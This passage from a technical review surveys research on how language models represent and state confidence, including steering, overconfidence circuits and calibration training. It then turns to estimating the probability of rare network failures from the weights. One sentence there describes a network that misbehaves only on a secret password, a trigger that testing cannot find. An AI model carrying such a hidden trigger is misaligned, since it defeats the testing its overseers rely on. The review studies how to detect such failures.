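| Short | From the final colon to the question and answer | 10% |
| Short | From the final colon to the line break | 21% |
| Short | From the line break to the answer | 20% |

Blocking an irrelevant token also changed about 10% of ratings, so the final colon doesn't seem to need direct access to the question or answer. With the short prompt, information moved from the answer to the line break mainly in layers 22 to 28, then from the line break to the final colon in layers 30 to 36, which matches the order in the steering results.

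With the full prompt, blocking only the path from the final colon to the line break had no effect. More than a hundred tokens of instructions lie between the two, and the signal probably reaches the colon through them. The evidence for stored confidence is therefore incomplete, because the model could evaluate the answer at those tokens instead of retrieving a confidence stored at the line break.

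The fourth row of the table shows that the line break can pass on much of the information from the answer, but not all of it. When only the line break could read the answer's last token, 20% of ratings changed, compared with 50% when no later token could. When Kumaran and colleagues applied the same restrictions to every token of the answer, the figures were 40% and 70%. They regard stored confidence as the main route, but not the only one.

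The line break played a similar role when the researchers asked for numerical ratings, when they used maths and exam questions, and when they tested Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion weights, restoring or swapping the line-break activations changed the model's confidence, but replacing them with an average did not. Information about confidence built up during the model's written reasoning, so it could probably retrieve the information from there instead. The researchers didn't test whether small changes to the prompt's wording would affect the mechanism.

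### What stated confidence adds to token probabilities

Stated confidence depends on much more than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Kumaran and colleagues tested how well six measures explained it: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance of the tokens' log probabilities, and the log probabilities of the first and last tokens. Together these explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Adding the line-break activations from layer 40 explained a further 38%.

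The paper interprets the stored signal as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. However, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the mean log probability did (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75). Some of the additional 38% could come from tendencies that affect the rating without making it more accurate, such as rating every answer about sport highly. Zhao and others have traced a circuit that inflates stated confidence.

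Kumaran and colleagues relate their results to two accounts of confidence from research on human and animal decisions. In a first-order account, the signal that selects an answer also determines confidence in it, while in a second-order account, a partly separate signal evaluates the answer.

*U-Space* uses this distinction to build an uncertainty measure that combines a first-order signal, which a model may be unable to put into words, with a signal based on the model's vocabulary. It computes the vocabulary signal by subtracting directions associated with certainty from directions associated with four forms of uncertainty: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and uncertainty in general.

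### Does confidence determine whether a model answers?

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without an option to decline and then with one. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the time. It was right on 69.1% of the questions it chose to answer, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer them all.

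The researchers used GPT-4o's token probabilities from the first round, after temperature scaling, to predict which questions it would decline in the second. In a model with several predictors, confidence had about ten times the effect of question difficulty, topic or the availability of relevant information. GPT-4o's behaviour roughly followed

P(decline) = σ((0.77 − c) / 0.20)

where c is its confidence. It declined half the time when its confidence was 77%. The formula gives a 73% chance of declining at 57% confidence and a 27% chance at 97%.

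A correlation like this doesn't show that confidence causes the model to decline, so the researchers also steered Gemma 3 27B. Without steering, it declined 28.2% of the questions. Steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

This evidence is weaker than the size of the change suggests. To find the steering direction, the researchers compared questions that the model was much more likely to answer than decline with questions on which the two were about equally likely. Steering along that direction would probably change how often the model declines even if the direction had little to do with confidence in the answer. The paper's statistical analysis attributes 67% of the effect to probability moving between declining and answering, but this nearly restates the result.

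The results for stated confidence don't have this problem. In all four models, stated confidence helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after accounting for token probabilities. But it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a model's decision to decline may depend partly on the less accurate of the two signals.

A model's activations contain some information about its stated confidence even before it answers. In the multiple-choice experiment, Gemma's activations just before the answer explained up to 39% of the variance in stated confidence, compared with about 20% in the trivia experiment. Multiple-choice prompts already include the options, so the model can compare them before it picks one.

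The models followed explicit instructions about confidence only loosely. When the researchers told GPT-4o to decline if its confidence was below a certain threshold, it declined more often as the threshold rose, but it was far too cautious. With a threshold of 46%, it declined about half of the questions on which its confidence was 80%. The same instruction had little effect on Gemma, which declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tested 20 rewordings and used the one that made Gemma decline most often at a threshold of 100%. At that threshold, 13 of the 20 made it decline more than 80% of the questions.

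### Can a model use this signal to find its own mistakes?

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B whether its answers to 7,227 trivia questions were correct, then let it answer again. The model labeled 98% of its right answers as correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% with the second answers.

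The paper argues that a first-order signal can't reveal errors, because the chosen answer is by definition the one that scores highest on that signal. But the most probable answer can be more likely to be wrong than right. If one answer has a probability of 30% and seven others have 10% each, the first is the best choice but has a 70% chance of being wrong.

The measurements are better evidence for a separate signal. Among wrong answers, token probabilities did not help predict which ones the model would reject (AUROC 0.48). Stated confidence did better (0.74), and a probe on the line-break activations, taken before the model had seen the request to check its answer, reached 0.96. But the probe predicts the model's verdict, not whether the answer is right, and the model approved most of its wrong answers.

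Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the line break affects these verdicts. Replacing the answer's tokens with averages almost eliminated the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the original line-break activations in layer 30 recovered about 74% of this ability. When the answer was intact, though, replacing the line-break activations with an average had no effect.

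The answer's last token seems to carry much of the same signal. Replacing its layer 27 activations with an average lowered a measure of error detection from 1.17 to 0.82. Replacing the line break's activations as well lowered it to 0.31. The line break can therefore supply the signal when the answer is missing, but it isn't necessary when the answer's last token is intact.

When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time. Stated confidence did not predict which changes would succeed (AUROC 0.52), and the line-break probe predicted them only weakly (0.61). The probe did much better (0.81 to 0.86) when the researchers gave the model wrong answers that it hadn't written. A developer could use such a probe to decide which answers the model should try again and which a person should check, but those decisions would often be wrong for the model's own mistakes.

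## Does intervening on those steps make confidence more accurate?

If a few components push a model's stated confidence too high, editing them should bring it closer to the model's accuracy. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Wired for Overconfidence* on two chat models with about 3 billion weights each, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. They used three sets of questions: PopQA, which has factual questions about people and things ranging from famous to obscure; NQOpen, which has questions typed into Google; and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

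### Finding the circuit

In each test, the model answered a question, and a second prompt then asked how confident it was in that answer, from 0 to 100. The stated number changes in jumps, such as from 80 to 90, so it has no useful gradient to trace back through the network. Zhao and colleagues instead measured how far the logits of high numbers, such as 80, 90 and 99, were above those of low numbers, such as 0, 10 and 20. This gap changes smoothly. If it falls by 2, the odds of a high rating over a low one fall by a factor of about 7 (e²).

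Zhao and colleagues kept only the questions the model got wrong, replaced its answer with the right one, and measured the gap again. If the model had called a politician a painter, for example, the second prompt would follow the answer "politician" instead. In some cases the gap fell by more than a set threshold, which means the model was less confident in the right answer than in its own wrong one. They looked for the circuit only in these cases, leaving out those in which the right answer raised the gap or made little difference.

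To find the connections responsible, they used a refinement of attribution patching. The basic method uses the gradient at only one point, which can go badly wrong. Suppose an output equals x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. If x rises from 0 to 4, the output rises by 1, but the gradient at x = 4 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero too. The refined method averages the gradient over m evenly spaced steps between the two values:

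effect ≈ (x_new − x_old) × (1/m) Σ (gradient at each step)

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first quarter of the way and 0 for the rest. The average is 0.25, so the estimate is 4 × 0.25 = 1, which is correct.

The highest-ranked components were feed-forward blocks and attention heads, mostly in middle and late layers, and they were largely the same across datasets. When Zhao and colleagues reworded the request for a rating in three ways, between six and eight of Qwen's top ten components stayed the same. They call the circuit compact, but in a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, the top ten components on NQOpen were the entire feed-forward blocks of ten consecutive layers.

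### Two edits, and two simpler corrections

Zhao and colleagues edited the ten highest-ranked components in two ways. Mean ablation replaces a component's output with an average, which removes anything specific to the question. Steering subtracts α times an "overconfidence direction", averaged over the selected cases, and leaves the rest of the output unchanged. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) for both, and for two methods that correct the stated confidence without changing the network.

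| Model and questions | Unedited | Mean ablation | Best steering | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.302 | 0.008 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.088 | 0.245 | 0.036 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.074 | 0.021 | 0.026 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.374 | 0.103 | 0.304 | 0.016 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.188 | – | – |
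| Qwen2.5-7B, PopQA | 0.647 | 0.155 | 0.068 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NQOpen | 0.626 | 0.615 | 0.109 | – | – |

Mean ablation almost eliminated Llama's calibration error on PopQA but had very little effect on MMLU or for the larger Qwen model on NQOpen. Steering was more dependable and usually worked best at a strength of 0.5 or 0.6. Stronger steering made calibration worse again.

Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an offset to labelled answers, beat the better of the two edits in all four comparisons. Zhao and colleagues fitted it on half the answers and tested it on the other half. They present their edits as a complement to such methods and do not claim to achieve the best calibration.

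Temperature scaling did badly on PopQA and NQOpen because it can lower a confidence of 77% towards 50%, but never below it. Llama answered only about 20% of PopQA questions correctly, so even a very high temperature leaves a gap of about 30 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, almost exactly the 0.302 in the table. Platt scaling adds an offset, which removes this limit.

The edits also need labelled answers. Zhao and colleagues needed the right answers to find the circuit, and the "best steering" column shows results for whichever strength worked best on the full dataset. But the strength needs little tuning, since using 0.6 for every model on MMLU and NQOpen would have raised ECE by at most 0.013. The edits might also hold up better than Platt scaling when the questions change, but Zhao and colleagues ran the search separately for each dataset and did not test this.

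### Lower confidence or better confidence?

As with Forecaster A, who assigned 70% to every answer, a low ECE does not require any knowledge of which answers are right. If a model has accuracy p and always states the same confidence c, its scores are

ECE = |c − p|
Brier score = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

A model that answers 20% of questions correctly and always states 20% confidence has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. After mean ablation, Llama's Brier score on PopQA was 0.161, about the same as that model's.

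Steering did slightly better. At a strength of 0.5, Llama's Brier score was 0.146, about 9% below the 0.160 that a constant forecast of 20% would score. The steered ratings therefore contained some information about which answers were right. The comparison depends on Llama's accuracy, since a constant forecast would score 0.172 if Llama were right 22% of the time. An accuracy near 20% is ordinary for this dataset, as *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) found a range of about 11% to 27% across the models it tested.

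The edit may not have added even that 0.014. If the original ratings were already somewhat higher for right answers than for wrong ones, lowering them all would improve the Brier score without changing their ranking. Comparing AUROC before and after the edit would show whether the ranking improved, but Zhao and colleagues do not report this comparison.

Results on the other datasets are similar. Qwen2.5-3B answered 20.8% of NQOpen questions correctly, so a constant confidence rating of 20.8% would give a Brier score of 0.165. The best steering lowered the score from 0.485 to 0.159, and the constant rating would have achieved 0.320 of that 0.326 improvement, or 98%. After mean ablation, ratings were still much too high, with an ECE of 0.374 and a Brier score of 0.304. A constant rating 0.374 above the accuracy would have almost the same Brier score, 0.165 + 0.374² ≈ 0.305.

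On MMLU, Qwen was right 62.5% of the time. The best steering improved its Brier score from 0.310 to 0.263, but always stating 62.5% confidence would have done better, at 0.234. Nearly all the measured benefit of these edits therefore seems to come from lowering confidence overall.

### Attachment to the model's own answer

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the circuit responds to an answer's truth. On PopQA, replacing Qwen's wrong answer with the right one lowered the logit gap by 8.50 on average. Replacing it with a different wrong answer of a plausible type lowered the gap by 7.71, and the search then found the same ten components. An unrelated answer of matching length lowered it by 8.68, slightly more than the right answer did. They conclude that the circuit reflects the answer the model has committed to and is largely insensitive to whether that answer is true.

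This conclusion applies to a selected set of questions on which the right answer had lowered the model's confidence, so the search was unlikely to find a mechanism that responds to the truth. When Zhao and colleagues ran the same search on cases in which the right answer raised confidence, they found a different circuit that relied more on attention heads. The two circuits had none of their top ten components in common. The edits may therefore have missed components that respond to the truth on at least some questions.

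A model might rate its own answer above any replacement because it favours whatever it has already said, or because it finds that answer the most plausible. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* separates these explanations by keeping the answer the same and changing who appears to have given it. Across six models, confidence was up to 26% higher when an answer appeared as the model's own than when it appeared to come from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's significantly reduced overconfidence. This requires changing only the prompt, so it can be done without access to the weights.

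Seo, Lim and Kim (2026), in *ADVICE*, trace overconfidence to ratings that depend too little on the answer, and they fine-tune models to make the ratings depend on it more. This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, who found in *Wired for Overconfidence* that changing the answer had a large effect. But the cases in that paper were chosen because the effect was large, and the typical effect on unselected questions could be much smaller.

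### A direction for expressing doubt

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, had already found that a single direction in the activations controls how much doubt a model expresses in its wording. This verbal uncertainty was only moderately correlated with semantic uncertainty, which is how much the model's answers vary in meaning, so a model can sound sure of an answer it would change if asked again.

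Ji and colleagues found that the mismatch between verbal and semantic uncertainty predicted hallucinations better than semantic uncertainty alone. This is evidence that the mismatch helps tell hallucinations from other answers, which lowering confidence across the board cannot do. They also changed the model's activations along the verbal-uncertainty direction while it answered, which reduced confident hallucinations in short answers by about 30% on average. That figure is harder to interpret because some of those answers may still be wrong. If a model gave 100 confident wrong answers and now gives 70, the other 30 may only have gained a phrase such as "I'm not certain". A model that hedged every answer would do even better on this measure, so the effect on right answers matters just as much.

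Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, adjust the steering for each question. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a probe on activations at the end of the question to predict how often the model would get that question right in 50 attempts. Correct the probe's estimates with isotonic regression.
2. On separate questions, measure the model's average stated confidence at many steering strengths.
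3. For a new question, choose the strength that should produce the probe's estimate, and steer the model while it states its confidence.

For example, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence on maths problems was 45.3% without steering and 29.3% at a steering strength of −0.5, so the program steers at about −0.5 when the probe estimates a 29% chance of success on a problem.

On maths problems, this lowered ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for a Mistral model and from 0.360 to 0.107 for a Qwen model. These scores aren't comparable with those of Zhao and colleagues, because Miao and Ungar compare a question's average rating with its success rate over 50 attempts. If the model solves a problem 30% of the time and its average rating is 30%, the problem adds nothing to their Brier score. The usual Brier score, which is calculated on single answers, would be 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

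This method can change which questions get the highest ratings, rather than only lowering them all. But the information about each question comes from the probe, so a program could display the probe's estimate directly, without steering. Miao and Ungar do not include that option in their comparison. Steering makes the model itself state the estimate, which may matter for a chatbot but does not make the estimate more accurate.

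Miao and Ungar also argue that models contain the information needed for accurate confidence, but their stated confidence doesn't reflect it. In their Qwen model, the direction that predicts accuracy and the one that predicts stated confidence are almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 would mean the same direction). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two probes can have directions at right angles and still give identical outputs. This happens, for example, if each probe reads a different activation and the two activations always have the same value. Miao and Ungar also looked for overlap in ten dimensions and found little more than between random directions, but ten-dimensional probes can have the same problem.

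In another comparison, they subtracted average activations for low confidence from those for high confidence, and did the same for accuracy. The resulting directions had a cosine similarity of up to 0.26 when the prompt only asked the model to rate its confidence, but as low as −0.63 when it also asked the model to solve the problem. They attribute this to reasoning that interferes with the confidence signal. However, the prompt asked for the rating first, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the instruction to solve the problem seems to have been enough to change the relationship.

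### Training the model to report its confidence

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence more accurately without locating a circuit. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, gave a model a reward of 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is its stated confidence. Damani and colleagues used the same reward, written differently.

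Accuracy on factual questions barely changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%, while ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. The trained model's Brier score was 28% lower than the 0.230 it would have got by stating 35.8% confidence in every answer. The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers also widened, which would not happen if training had lowered confidence equally for all answers. These results are much stronger evidence of useful confidence than those from the circuit edits, although the questions and models were different.

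The comparison with output recalibration is less fair. Before training, 88.5% of wrong answers had confidence above 50%. The share was 69.4% with temperature scaling and 3.2% with training. But the model was wrong on most of these questions, and temperature scaling can't move confidence below 50%. Guo, Gu and colleagues did not include Platt scaling, which can.

To find what had changed inside the model, they then compared its activations at the confidence rating before and after training. A measure of how similar the two sets are in shape stayed close to 1, its maximum, in every layer. The predicted probabilities had changed mainly for the digits of the rating and hardly at all for the reasoning. They also trained a model to write a marker of uncertainty whenever a step in its reasoning seemed unreliable. That model's weights changed by a similar amount, but its late-layer activations became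 progressively different from the original ones.

Guo, Gu and colleagues conclude that confidence training sharpens a signal the pretrained model already has. The evidence fits both this conclusion and Miao and Ungar's view that the information is present but poorly expressed. It does not rule out that training adds a small new computation, because a similarity measure over whole activations can miss a change in a single direction, and a single direction is enough to control stated confidence.

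### Two accounts of stated confidence

Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B evaluates an answer soon after writing it and stores the result for later. Zhao and colleagues describe late components that raise confidence ratings largely regardless of whether the answer is correct. In Qwen, they also compared this circuit with the one that retrieves facts. The circuits shared only about three of their top ten components, and the effects of their connections were almost unrelated in size and sign.

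Two differences between the experiments could explain the contrast. Gemma has about nine times as many weights as the models in *Wired for Overconfidence*, and may be better at evaluating its answers. Kumaran and colleagues studied both right and wrong answers, while Zhao and colleagues searched only among wrong answers that the model preferred to the correct one.

The form of the rating also affects how confident a model appears. Kumaran and colleagues mainly used ten classes with verbal labels, while Zhao and colleagues asked for a number. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model that should have been uncertain expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, in 27% when it could decline to answer, and in 80% when it gave a number. The circuit that Zhao and colleagues found may therefore partly reflect a tendency to write high numbers.

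The two accounts are also compatible. A model could evaluate its answer early and store the result, and late components could then raise its stated confidence regardless of that result. Kumaran and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since Gemma's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than its token probabilities did.

An experiment combining the two methods could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers would take a random sample of one model's answers, both right and wrong. They would copy activations from the line break after high-rated answers to the line break after low-rated ones, once with the late components intact and once with them ablated. If the components only add a bias, ablation should lower the ratings, but the copied activations should still change them and AUROC should stay about the same. If the components carry the evaluation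 to the rating, ablation should block the effect of copying and push AUROC towards 0.5. Repeating the test in small and large models of one family, with both verbal and numerical ratings, would show how much of the disagreement comes from model size and how much from the question asked.

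## Can the probability of a rare failure be computed from a network's weights?

Testing provides little information about failures too rare to appear in the tests. At 95% confidence, passing N tests rules out only failure rates above about 3/N, because a network with a failure rate of 3/N would pass all N tests with probability (1 − 3/N)ᴺ, which is about 5%. A network that passes a million tests could still fail on up to 3 inputs in a million, or 3,000 times in a billion uses.

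Mechanistic estimation tries to calculate such rates from a network's weights instead of counting failures on sampled inputs. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* uses a hypothetical catastrophe to show how this could help. The catastrophe happens only when three conditions hold at once, and each holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, and sampling would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to find a case. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, using a minimum of about a million inputs per condition, or three million in total. These estimates would be rough, because each condition would turn up only about once in a million inputs. With 100 million inputs per condition, the error in each estimate would be about 10%.

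The conditions might share a cause, which would make the estimate too low. If the same inputs trigger all three, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, or 10¹² times the estimate. Even if a shared cause triggers all three on only one input in a billion, the true probability is about 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate, and a sample of three million inputs has only a 0.3% chance of including such a case.

### Rare outputs of small language models

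*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared several methods on trained transformers with one, two and four layers. The rare event was a particular token getting the highest logit. There were eight kinds of input, such as Python code, Spanish text and hexadecimal characters, and the tokens in each input were drawn independently. Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (4.3 billion) inputs of each kind to measure the true probabilities, then chose tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model only about 2¹⁶ (65,536) times, so most of these tokens would probably never get the highest logit in an ordinary sample of that size.

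Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, q, that makes the rare event more common, and then corrects for the change:

P(event) = E_q[ (p(x)/q(x)) × 1(event happens on x) ]

Here p(x) is the original probability of input x, and the last factor is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model fails exactly when its input starts with a certain word, and the probability of such an input is 10⁻⁶. If q raises this probability to 0.5, half the samples fail. Each failure counts for 10⁻⁶/0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁶, so the average over all samples is 10⁻⁶, which is the original failure probability.

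One version of the method used gradients to choose tokens that raise the target's logit, treating each position separately. The other took a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so it could find tokens that matter only in combination.

Activation extrapolation can estimate an event's probability without finding an input that causes it. Its main version records the activations just before the final logits and splits each set into two uncorrelated parts. It assumes the parts are independent, so it can combine the first part from any input with the second part from any other. This turns 65,536 inputs into 4.3 billion artificial cases. A simpler version fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

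Wu and Hilton scored an estimate p̂ of a true probability p with the loss p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1. An exact estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. The table shows averages over the eight kinds of input. The first row is for a method that gives every token the same estimate, which is about the best that ordinary sampling could do here.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
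|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant estimate | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian fit to the logit gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling gave the best estimates at every model size. Its random-walk version did best on the larger models, probably because more of their behaviour depends on combinations of tokens. Recombining activations improved with more samples but levelled off at a worse score than importance sampling, so the assumption of independence was itself wrong. All the scores somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities of other tokens, which a developer worried about an unknown failure wouldn't have.

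Importance sampling also fails when inputs that trigger the rare output are too hard to find, a case these tests did not include. For example, a model might compute SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 seemingly random bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, so importance sampling would estimate that output's probability as zero, but treating the bits as random gives a good estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶. A network that misbehaves only when its input contains a particular password could be equally hard to catch by searching.

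### The matching sampling principle

ARC has since adopted a more precise goal, which also replaces its earlier search for a general heuristic estimator. It conjectures that whatever people can estimate by running a network on random inputs, a mechanistic method can estimate at least as accurately in the same time, if it has a suitable explanation of the network's structure. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. In symbols, there should be an estimator G such that

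E_c[ (G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])² ] ≤ ε² E_c[ Var_x M_θ(c, x) ]

and G takes no longer than a constant multiple of (time to run M_θ once)/ε².

M_θ is a network with weights θ, x is a random input, and π is the explanation, which can be about as long as the list of weights. The tolerance ε sets the accuracy. Averaging the outputs for 1/ε² random inputs would give exactly the error on the right-hand side, so ε = 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 inputs. The context c is a second random input that varies the question so that π can't simply contain the answer.

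ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main idea is that an estimator must not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a rough analysis of a function with 20 input bits, and so 1,048,576 possible inputs, suggests an average output of 0. Someone then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. With no further explanation, a mechanistic estimator would adjust the rough estimate only for those 100 inputs, and return 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001. It could return 1 only if π explained why the function always outputs 1.

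ARC believes the principle because it thinks surprising results have causes. Suppose a simple analysis predicts that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, but the true rate is 49%. Several parts of the circuit might be correlated because they use the same inputs, and π could describe that correlation. Or only ten of the bits might matter, and the circuit might happen to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Then π would specify the ten bits, and the estimator would check the combinations directly.

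Matching sampling is not nearly enough for rare failures. An event with a small probability p has a variance of about p, so the principle allows a typical error of ε√p. If p is 10⁻¹² and ε is 0.001, this error is 10⁻⁹, a thousand times the probability. An estimator that always returned zero would meet this standard. ARC expects that a method able to match sampling on every network would do far better on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure to exploit. The case for safety depends on this expectation.

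### From one unit to a whole network

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) outperformed sampling for wide, random multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the simplest kind of layered network. Their method, cumulant propagation, calculates how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer without running the network on any input.

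The simplest case is one ReLU unit whose input Z is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The unit's average output is

E[max(Z, 0)] = ∫₀^∞ z · exp(−z²/2σ²)/(σ√(2π)) dz = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.40σ

The average of its squared output is σ²/2, because it sets the negative half of a symmetric distribution to zero. The variance is therefore σ²/2 − σ²/(2π) ≈ 0.34σ². If the input has a nonzero mean μ, the average output is μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian.

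For a whole network, the simplest version of the method works as follows:

1. Start with the known input distribution. Here every input is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Calculate the mean and variance of each weighted sum in the first layer. The mean is the weighted sum of the input means. If the inputs are independent, the variance is the sum of their variances times the squared weights.
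3. Treat each sum as Gaussian and use the ReLU formulas to get the mean and variance of each unit's output.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every layer, and read off the mean at the end.

Suppose two units compute max(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, 0) and max(0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂, 0). Both weighted sums have variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so each unit has an average output of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. A unit in the next layer subtracts half the second output from the first and applies another ReLU. Its input has a mean of 0.20 and a variance of 0.34 + 0.25 × 0.34 ≈ 0.43, so the formula gives an average output of 0.37.

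The true answer is 0.32. The estimate is about 15% too high because the last unit's input isn't Gaussian. For example, it is exactly zero a quarter of the time, when both earlier units are off. In a network with hundreds of units per layer and random weights, each unit's input is the sum of many small contributions, so it is much closer to Gaussian.

Cumulants are statistics that describe a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. The third-order cumulant of three activations is the average product of their deviations from their means. All cumulants of order three and above are zero for a Gaussian, so these higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from one.

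Tracking higher orders makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation. A layer of 256 units has 65,536 combinations of two units, 16.8 million of three and 4.3 billion of four, counting different orderings separately. Wu and colleagues store the larger tables in a compressed form, which saves a factor of about the network's width. When they track cumulants up to order K in a network of width n, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ.

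That result depends on using a more accurate formula for each unit's variance than for its covariances with other units. In a wide random network, the covariances are small, so a rough formula for them adds little error, but the variances don't shrink as the network gets wider. When Wu and colleagues removed the more accurate variance formula and a related correction, their error stopped falling with width, and the method performed worse than sampling.

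### Results for random networks

For a network of width n with a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues proved that reaching a squared error of order ε² takes on the order of n/ε² operations, compared with n²/ε² for sampling. At a width of 256, that is 256 times fewer operations, ignoring constant factors. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and requires ε² to be at most of order 1/n². It concerns the average error over random weights, so it doesn't guarantee a good estimate for every network.

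The experiments used ReLU networks of width 256 and compared methods that used the same number of arithmetic operations. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had a squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling's. With four hidden layers, their squared error was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the method did worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to order four.

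The estimates become less accurate in deeper networks because errors in each layer's estimate carry over to the next. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows like (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. Going from two layers to eight would then multiply the squared error of the fourth-order version by 4⁴ = 256, whereas sampling's squared error, relative to the variance of the output, stays the same. Their code also often took longer to run than sampling, which the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes to a lack of optimisation for the hardware.

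The advantage was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in a four-layer network with a threshold that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3, and estimated how often this happens. Their third-order method used about as many operations as running the network on 5,695 inputs. Sampling that many inputs is useless for probabilities much below 1 in 5,695, but their method had a relative error below 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, or about 2 in a million. It beat every alternative down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695. Below that, no method was much better than guessing zero.

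Small errors matter more in the tail of a distribution than near its centre. For a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.7, the chance of exceeding 3 is about 9 in a million. A 1% increase in the standard deviation raises that chance by about 20%. Asymmetry matters too, which is why tracking third-order cumulants helped. A network that looked safe under a Gaussian approximation could fail many times more often than predicted if its output had a longer upper tail.

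These networks were untrained, and their random weights kept the higher-order cumulants small enough to ignore. Training can make particular ones large. Suppose a and b are independent and each equals 1 or −1 with equal probability, and training produces a third activation c = ab. Every pair of the three is uncorrelated, so a method that tracked only means and covariances would treat them as independent and give a 1/8 chance that all three equal 1. The true chance is 1/4, because c is always 1 when a and b are. A third-order method would capture this dependence, but any method that stopped at order 19 would miss a similar pattern among 20 activations.

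### A contest with deeper networks

In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd opened the method to outside competition. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes the task as estimating the average outputs of random ReLU networks with 256 units per layer, using a limited number of operations. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, though ARC strongly expected the best methods to avoid sampling. In the warm-up round, which used networks with eight hidden layers, the best entries seem to have combined third-order cumulant propagation with small trained networks that refined the results.

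The first main phase increased the depth to 32 layers, where sampling did better. *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* (Henry, 2026), a contestant's AI-assisted write-up, reports an average squared error of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ for second-order cumulant propagation and 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, about 39 times lower, for Henry's own sampling method. Henry also reports that sampling methods won the phase on raw accuracy.

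The difference in efficiency is smaller than the 39-fold gap. By Wu and colleagues' operation counts, second-order cumulant propagation takes about as much computation as running the network on 900 inputs, while the contest's budget allowed roughly 68,000. If the sampling method's error is inversely proportional to the number of inputs, its error with 900 inputs would have been about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, or twice that of cumulant propagation. But unlike cumulant propagation, sampling can use the rest of the budget to improve its answer.

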